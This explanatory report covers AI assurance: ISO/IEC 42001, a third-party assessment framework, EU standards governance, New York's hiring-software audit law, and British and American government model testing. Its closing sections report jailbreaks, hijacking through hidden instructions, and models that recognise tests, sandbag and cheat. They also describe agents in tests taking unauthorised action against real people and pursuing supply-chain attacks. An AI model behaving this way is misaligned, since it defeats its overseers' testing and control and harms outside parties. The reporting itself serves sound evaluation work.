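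Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, after an outside certifier checks their management system for AI. The certifier looks at whether the company has a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Suppose the software firm measures an impact ratio of 0.7, records it, discusses it at the quarterly risk meeting and plans to look into it next year. It could well keep its certificate while the tool continues to put one ethnic group at a disadvantage. The certificate is useful to the supermarket as evidence that someone at the firm is responsible for noticing such problems, but it is not evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

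The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable as the quality management standard for the AI Act because the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A discrimination scandal that drives away no customers might be a small risk under the ISO definition and a large one under the Act's.

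### A framework for examining both process and results

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for outside assessors that covers both how an organisation builds its system and what the system does. The assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and people the system affects. A chart shows how involved each role should be at each of seven stages, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after launch. The assessor interviews people from each role using a prepared set of questions, and collects data, code, models and documents.

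The assessor then fills in a matrix that grades both the process and its outcome for each topic as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. For example, one topic is whether the system fits the organisation's existing work. A team that never considered this gets "lagging" for process, and a system that is worse than the old way of working gets "lagging" for outcome. The report ends with one of four overall grades:

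- The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
- The system falls short of baseline expectations.
- It meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
- It meets best practice.

A separate grade for inadequate access is a good idea, because it stops a company from turning its own secrecy into a pass.

The researchers tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four employees at a large private firm about a tool that tagged business documents, and seven people at a public agency about a system meant to help allocate housing assistance. They found that the firm's leaders had pushed for the tagging tool because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite scant evidence that the tool was feasible. The leaders had not properly consulted its intended users, who received it badly in testing, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency,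 a staff member who would use the system could not find out how it affected people's lives. An accuracy test would probably have missed both problems.

Six experts in auditing or governance also reviewed the framework, and most thought it sound and learnable. However, one considered it too general, another thought it less suited to general-purpose models, and some expected different assessors to reach different judgements. The thresholds make such differences more likely, because Kim and colleagues based them on earlier research and their own experience. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to such an assessment.

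The trials are weak evidence that the framework works. The researchers applied it themselves, revised it between the two cases and interviewed nobody in need of housing. They also did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documentation, so they tested the interviews but barely tested the half of the framework that grades outcomes. It would help if two assessors graded the same system separately and compared their results. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the research centre that funded the work, and NIST also contributed.

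### Value choices and the mandate to make them

Raising the CV tool's threshold from 85% to 90% would protect another five in every hundred suitable applicants from wrongful rejection, but might drive smaller software firms out of the market. Statistics and engineering can't settle whether that is worth it. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objects that the EU has left such choices to private committees, which it says large technology companies dominate. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* accepts part of the premise, noting that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" to protect fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) had already acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into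 a product safety law might appear to be a new challenge for standards.

The Commission replies that the committee does have a mandate. Elected legislators chose to rely on standards, the Commission's request defines the committee's task, and no standard has legal effect until the Commission has reviewed and cited it. Parliament or a member state can then object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation. These controls are real but too coarse to settle a dispute over a threshold. The Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content if a standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law, and thresholds of 85% and 90% both fit the law's word "appropriate".

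The Commission cites a questionnaire on the committee's membership in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts. It also funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests, and the small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management. This weakens the charge that big companies dominate. But the Commission admits that it has no official figures and cannot see who employs the experts, and some of the "independent" experts could be consultants with industry clients. Headcounts are also little help in working out who writes the drafts. The Commission is more convincing when it argues that the work needs industry's technical knowledge. That is a good reason to have engineers design the sampling method, but it gives them no special authority to decide how many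 people a tool may wrongly reject.

Secrecy makes the dispute hard to resolve. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the court did not decide whether this extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission argues that it does not, because drafts have no legal effect and disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the record accompanying the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*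 (2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission to be more open.

Taking these choices away from the committee would not necessarily give them to anyone with a better mandate. If the accuracy standard doesn't set a threshold, the software firm, which is unelected, will choose one. The Commission could instead use common specifications to set the few numbers that involve the most important value judgements, such as a minimum recall for every group, and let the committee decide how to measure them.

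## New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software

New York City made nearly the opposite choice, specifying what auditors must measure but setting no minimum score. *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor calculate its impact ratios every year, and to publish the results. No government had required such audits of commercial software before. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and, after two postponements, began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

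### Which tools count and who must act

Suppose the supermarket chain uses the CV tool to fill jobs at its New York office. The law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. It covers the screening of applications as well as the final choice. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the three situations in which a tool meets this test under the city's rules:

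- The employer relies only on the tool's output, such as a score or ranking.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it, or a human, had reached on other grounds.

The law covers the CV tool if its cut-off alone decides which applications recruiters never see. If the supermarket instead shows recruiters every application and gives the tool's score a weight of 30%, with 35% each for experience and availability, the same software falls outside the law. The European Commission, by contrast, treats human involvement as irrelevant to whether a hiring tool is high-risk. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) blame industry lobbying for narrowing New York's definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

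Employers, not software firms, must make sure that their hiring software has been audited within the past year. New York has authority over employers who hire there, but most software firms are based elsewhere. A software firm may commission an audit of its own tool for customers to use, but the employer remains responsible, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the software firm. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

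The supermarket must then post a summary on the careers section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The supermarket must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but a general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law, but applicants have no right to a human reviewer just because they prefer one.

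DCWP enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine applied to each audit or each candidate. A large employer could owe far more if it applied to each candidate. Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, and the city keeps no public collection of them.

### The impact ratio and its uncertainty

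DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the formula that auditors must use:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 applicants in one group, or 30%, and 22 of 100 in another, or 22%. The second group's impact ratio is 0.22 / 0.30, or 0.73. Under the "four-fifths rule," US federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8, like this one, as a rough sign of discrimination.

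With only 22 people selected from the smaller group, however, luck could have produced much of the difference. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty is to work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/22 − 1/100 + 1/120 − 1/400) = 0.203

Multiplying 0.203 by 1.96 gives 0.398, the 95% margin of error on the logarithmic scale. The auditor converts this to a factor by raising e to the power 0.398, which gives 1.49. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 0.73 by 1.49 gives an interval from about 0.49 to about 1.09. The data are therefore consistent with a tool that selects the smaller group about half as often as the other group, and with one that slightly favours the smaller group.

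| Applicants in the two groups | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 100 | 120 and 22 | 0.73 | 0.49 to 1.09 |
| 4,000 and 1,000 | 1,200 and 220 | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.83 |
| 8,400 and 2,100 | 2,520 and 462 | 0.73 | 0.67 to 0.80 |

With ten times the original data, an auditor could tell that the groups' selection rates differ, but not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. Determining that would take about 21 times the original data, or 10,500 applicants. The supermarket, which receives forty thousand applications a year, could reach that number for its largest groups, but few employers receive so many applications.

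The law does not require auditors to report a confidence interval, and DCWP has set no standard for statistical significance. Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing ratios based on very few people, but it often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the audit.

If a ratio is low, Local Law 144 requires the supermarket to publish it, but not to explain the result, fix the tool or stop using it. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and DCWP refers complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Under those laws, neither a ratio of 0.73 nor one of 0.85 is enough to establish whether discrimination occurred.

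### What the ratio leaves out

Because the CV tool gives scores, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Few employers interview half their applicants, so this can hide a disparity. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 550 people in one group and 450 in the other score above the median. The impact ratio is 450/550, or 0.82. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the top tenth will contain about 122 people from the higher-scoring group and 78 from the other, a ratio of 0.64. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could therefore publish an impact ratio of 0.82 when the ratio among the people it interviews is 0.64.

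The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool can recognise a good applicant. A tool that picked people at random would score close to 1, given enough data. One submission in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* warned before the rules were final that audits which ignored the validity of scores would probably mislead people. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interviewer entirely in German and received 6 out of 9 for her English. That software could still have had impact ratios close to 1 if it was equally bad at judging everybody.

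The ratio also doesn't reflect who chose to apply. If a company's advertisements reach mainly men, the few women who see them may be unusually well qualified and do well in the audit. The law doesn't cover software that searches a CV database or invites people to apply, so audits don't have to examine that earlier stage.

Auditors must leave out the many applicants who decline to state their race or sex, and may not guess their category from a name. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculated how much these exclusions could change the results by assuming that everyone with missing details belonged to the same group. In the example above, suppose that another 50 applicants left the question blank. If all 50 belonged to the smaller group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 22/150 and its ratio 0.49. If the tool selected them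 all, the rate would be 72/150 and the ratio 1.6.

The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are extreme, but 83% of the audits they examined had some missing data, and in several audits the applicants with missing details far outnumbered the rest. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing details, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that these applicants were distributed like everyone else, 28% would have been below 0.8.

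Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose a large employer uses a tool to select 270 of 900 women and 270 of 900 men, while a small one uses it to select 18 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.6 at the small employer but 0.96 in the pooled data. The rules let the small employer publish the 0.96 if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling gives small employers enough data for a precise estimate, but that estimate describes the tool's customers on average.

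The required categories also leave out disability and age. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit limited to sex and race could have missed such rejections, since the software could reject older people of every race and both sexes at similar rates.

### What employers have published

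For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything they had missed, which turned up two more audits.

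Researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Eleven employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted audits.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have concluded that its software is exempt, or may have hidden the report where a student could not find it in half an hour. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Their sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops, warehouses or restaurants.

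By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of work, Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may be exempt from the law, so this comparison does not give a rate of non-compliance. The law requires a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

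The quality of the audits varied widely. About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when real data are too scarce. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores contained no information about the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Another auditor gave passing results even when most applicants' demographic details were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had given a failing one.

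Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found nine of 386 below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, so if one ratio in forty were low and these were scattered at random, about half the reports would contain one. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, especially in small groups. None of the low ratios Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women overall, where the groups are usually largest.

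Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The auditors said they had great difficulty getting data from employers and software firms, and they disagreed about who was qualified to conduct an audit. The researchers concluded that the law failed to create an effective audit regime. Some of them had argued for their own views when the city was writing the rules, and some auditors with published audits declined to take part. The auditors' criticism still deserves some weight because they make money from the law.

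### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system ineffective. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 information line to complain about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that 311 told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting Group, one of the main firms conducting these bias audits.

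DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and how companies posted the results. These were not legal findings, and one company could have several. DCWP had taken the 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers that had already published audits, so it was checking the employers most likely to comply and could not learn anything about those that had published no audits.

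DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help in judging possible violations. Mayuga (2025), its commissioner at the time, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described its approach as "education-first".

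DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this was partly because it had not looked for it. It accepted ten of the thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

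The agency has changed more than the law since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given DCWP more money and staff, and that the agency has a new research and analytics division. DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he emphasised enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech in autumn 2026. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees, but does not order more audits.

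Under Levine, DCWP has shown that it can act on a large scale. In February, DCWP (2026) announced that it was inspecting employment agencies across the city and had sent compliance notices to more than 270. That campaign targeted exploitative agencies and was separate from Local Law 144. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to list the hiring software they use before DCWP contacts them, but this advice is a forecast, not evidence of enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published their study in 2025.

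### Why so few employers publish audits

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which probably explains much of the lack of published audits. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Few employers replied, and those with something to hide were perhaps less likely to, but the answer is plausible because the law's definition of covered software depends on how much weight an employer gives the software's score. Only the employer knows the weight, and it can change the weight on paper without changing how its recruiters behave.

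Some employers have avoided the law by giving up the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found employers doing this even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. This is lawful, and may even be a success if the tools were biased, but human recruiters can be biased too, and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

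Relying on complaints works badly because applicants rarely know what to complain about. DCWP asks them for the tool's name and type, which they would normally learn from the notice that a law-breaking employer has failed to provide. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that DCWP has this power and rarely uses it. The Comptroller's reading of the law fits better with DCWP's review of 32 companies, which did not depend on complaints.

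Publishing audit results could also lead to discrimination lawsuits, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned employers in *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it, as Wright and colleagues report. At least one employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

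Wright and colleagues calculate that a single violation could cost at most $547,500 over a year, and argue that a discrimination case could cost much more. One case they cite, against iTutorGroup, settled for less, but a class action by thousands of applicants could cost far more. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal outcomes, and since then the risk has come mainly from private lawsuits. Fear of lawsuits cannot be the whole explanation, because about half of the published audits contain a low ratio. That fear probably matters most to employers whose results are bad for a large group.

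The three explanations reinforce one another. An employer with a bad result has a reason to stay silent, it can use the definition to argue that the law doesn't cover its software, and the city has rarely tested that argument. If the city only toughened enforcement, DCWP could still spend months establishing how much weight a recruiter gave a score, because the definition depends on it. Wright and colleagues would cover any system that reduces applicants to a score or ranking, whatever the employer says it does with the result. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, although the intervals above show that a small employer could fail it by chance.

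Connecticut has chosen a lighter rule, which from October 2027 will require employers to tell people about such tools but not to audit them (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers will have some reason to test their software, though they won't have to publish the results. To deal with employers that publish nothing, New York could keep its audits and also require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants. Failing to declare would break the law, and an employer that declared such software but published no audit would have to explain why.

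## Government bodies that test AI models themselves

Several governments have hired researchers to test frontier models, whereas New York left the testing of hiring software to auditors whom employers choose and pay. Britain founded the first such government body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), in November 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both concentrate on threats to national security and public safety, such as models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so neither is likely to test whether the model behind a CV-screening tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names.

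### From agreement to report

The work starts with a voluntary agreement, because neither institute can order a company to hand over a model. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The company then gives the testers access to the model before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers frequently supply a version with reduced safeguards or none. Testers can use that version to learn what help a thief could get from stolen weights, then test the finished product to see how hard an ordinary user would have to work for the same help.

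The testers pick a few risks and begin with automated tests. Software sets the model hundreds of questions or tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer, and scores the results. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use it. Harder exercises require the model to carry out a long series of steps across a simulated network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations, according to AISI.

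Specialists also try to bypass the model's safeguards, using techniques called jailbreaks. They look especially for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The testers report what they find to the company, which can fix the faults before launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The company decides what to do about them, and under a voluntary agreement it can release the model anyway.

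The institute sometimes publishes a summary. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that developers had still not released.

### Four public testers

AISI is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own. Of the four bodies below, only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model, under Article 92 of the AI Act. Australia's institute, part of the country's industry department, is the newest. In May 2026 it agreed to share research and testing methods with AISI.

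| Body | How it gets access | Resources | Testing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | £100 million for the taskforce it grew out of, in 2023; a further £120 million announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | More than 30 models by December 2025 |
| US CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
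| EU AI Office | Legal power since August 2026 | About 140 staff for all its work; about €9 million set aside for outside technical help | Just beginning |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Voluntary cooperation | A$29.9 million | Just beginning |

The British model count comes from techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It can't be compared with the American count because a single model can go through several evaluations. Funding is easier to compare. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the new British funding at $161 million, about sixteen times what Congress allowed for the American institute's first year, although the British money may have to cover several years.

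AISI has published the most. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. Models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but the time they needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

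In July 2026 AISI reported that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had hacking skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that finds a dangerous skill in a closed model may have only about half a year before people can download an open-weight model with the same skill and remove its safeguards.

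CAISI's best-known findings concern Chinese models, which it can test without the developer's permission because the weights are public. In autumn 2025 it reported that a model from DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

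### The American turn of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. On 5 May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements support testing in classified environments. American testing was still voluntary at this point, both formally and in practice.

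President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order told agencies to develop a classified benchmark for hacking skills, and put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". It also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer than 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

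Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, welcomed the design but argued that it should have been mandatory. However, an article in Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have made it mandatory without a statute, and the order cited no statute that authorized this.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including that of its own employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

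The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique exposed a few software faults and produced code to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including competitors', and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can repeat the comparison. The government has offered no comparable evidence for its account.

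Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. A rule like this would have let both sides debate the jailbreak's severity instead of each other's motives. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right.

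The legal basis was uncertain too. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a letter that immediately requires a single company to get an export licence, without public consultation, as it had done to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Such controls fit model weights reasonably well, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, and it is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review concludes that no single legal regime squarely supports the order.

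Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong, so it is unclear why the old ones had justified a ban. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a criterion that another developer could not test a model against.

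Also on 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later, and completed its voluntary framework in August without publishing it.

Adam Conner wrote that article and made the argument again in Lawfare in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner works for a progressive think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had reached the same conclusion by June. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme a de facto regime of involuntary preapproval.

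The administration can reply that its order rules out licensing and that OpenAI agreed to wait. The Anthropic case is also weaker evidence of licensing, because the company released both models without needing permission and the government acted three days later, which resembles a product recall. GPT-5.6 is the better example, since OpenAI held back a finished model until officials approved it, two weeks after seeing the government act against Anthropic. "Licensing" is a fair description of that launch, though a proper licensing system would also include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and define a process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

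### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers give an AI agent 3,000 ordinary tasks and it never takes a harmful action. If it has a probability p of failing on each task, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^3,000

The testers can rule out any p that would make a clean record very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/3,000, or 0.1%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For any large number of trials n without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

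| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this allows, at ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but few testers could run 30 million trials of an agent that works for hours on each task.

The bound also holds only if the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 100 tasks and ran each 30 times, and the agent nearly always behaves the same way on the same task, the 3,000 runs provide little more information than 100 independent trials. The bound is then closer to 3%.

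Even independent trials produce results that apply only to uses like the ones tested. A customer may give the agent different tools or let it run for a week. Attackers will also keep trying, and someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts against a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor published an experiment on hijacking, in which an agent encounters malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts.

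Test results also depend on computing power, because an agent can often solve harder problems if it is allowed to work for longer. AISI found that tests that cap computing power can make models look less capable than they are. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that the most informative tests may be expensive. A poorly funded tester is therefore likely to underestimate what a model can do.

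### Models that recognise a test

These calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but a model that can tell the difference might not. In April 2026, AISI placed an agent built with the open-source program OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the researchers' precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

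Suppose a model fails in 1% of real uses but never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. Its failure rate under test is 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. It has about a 22% chance of showing no failures in 3,000 trials, in which case the testers would report an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate in use. Running more trials would eventually expose some failures, but the measured rate would still be twenty times too low.

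A model could also hide its abilities by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI staged a contest in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried ten methods to identify them, but could not do so reliably. A little extra training on the task restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. A model that began sandbagging without being trained to do so might be easier or harder to detect.

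Cheating is already common. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking skills. When a model finds the answer by an unintended route, its score is a poor measure of its hacking skill, and testers notice only if they read the record of what the model did.

### For and against testing by the state

The strongest reason for governments to test models themselves is that they know things private auditors cannot. Judging whether a model would help someone build a nerve agent requires knowing at which steps most people who try fail, and much of that knowledge is classified. CAISI can bring in specialists from across government and test in classified facilities. But this secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the NSA's benchmark, and a developer whose model crosses the threshold may struggle to dispute the result.

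Public testers also have no client to please, since taxpayers fund them. But they depend on the companies for access, which could make them reluctant to embarrass a developer whose next model they want to test. AISI's record offers some reassurance. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people install) in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

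Government testers evidently face the same problem as AI companies in containing the agents they test. During a routine hacking test at AISI, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident, tightened its security and published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack.

In September the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI's access resumed after 17 days. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but it would not settle what a company should do if the US government forbade it to comply. The AI Office could face the same conflict.

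Political direction is a larger worry in the United States. CAISI belongs to the department that withdrew Anthropic's models, and its duties include serving as the industry's main point of contact in government and assessing international competition in AI. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar capabilities. Good test results may therefore not determine what happens to a model. None of this shows that CAISI's scientists distorted a result, and by Anthropic's account their findings favoured the company.

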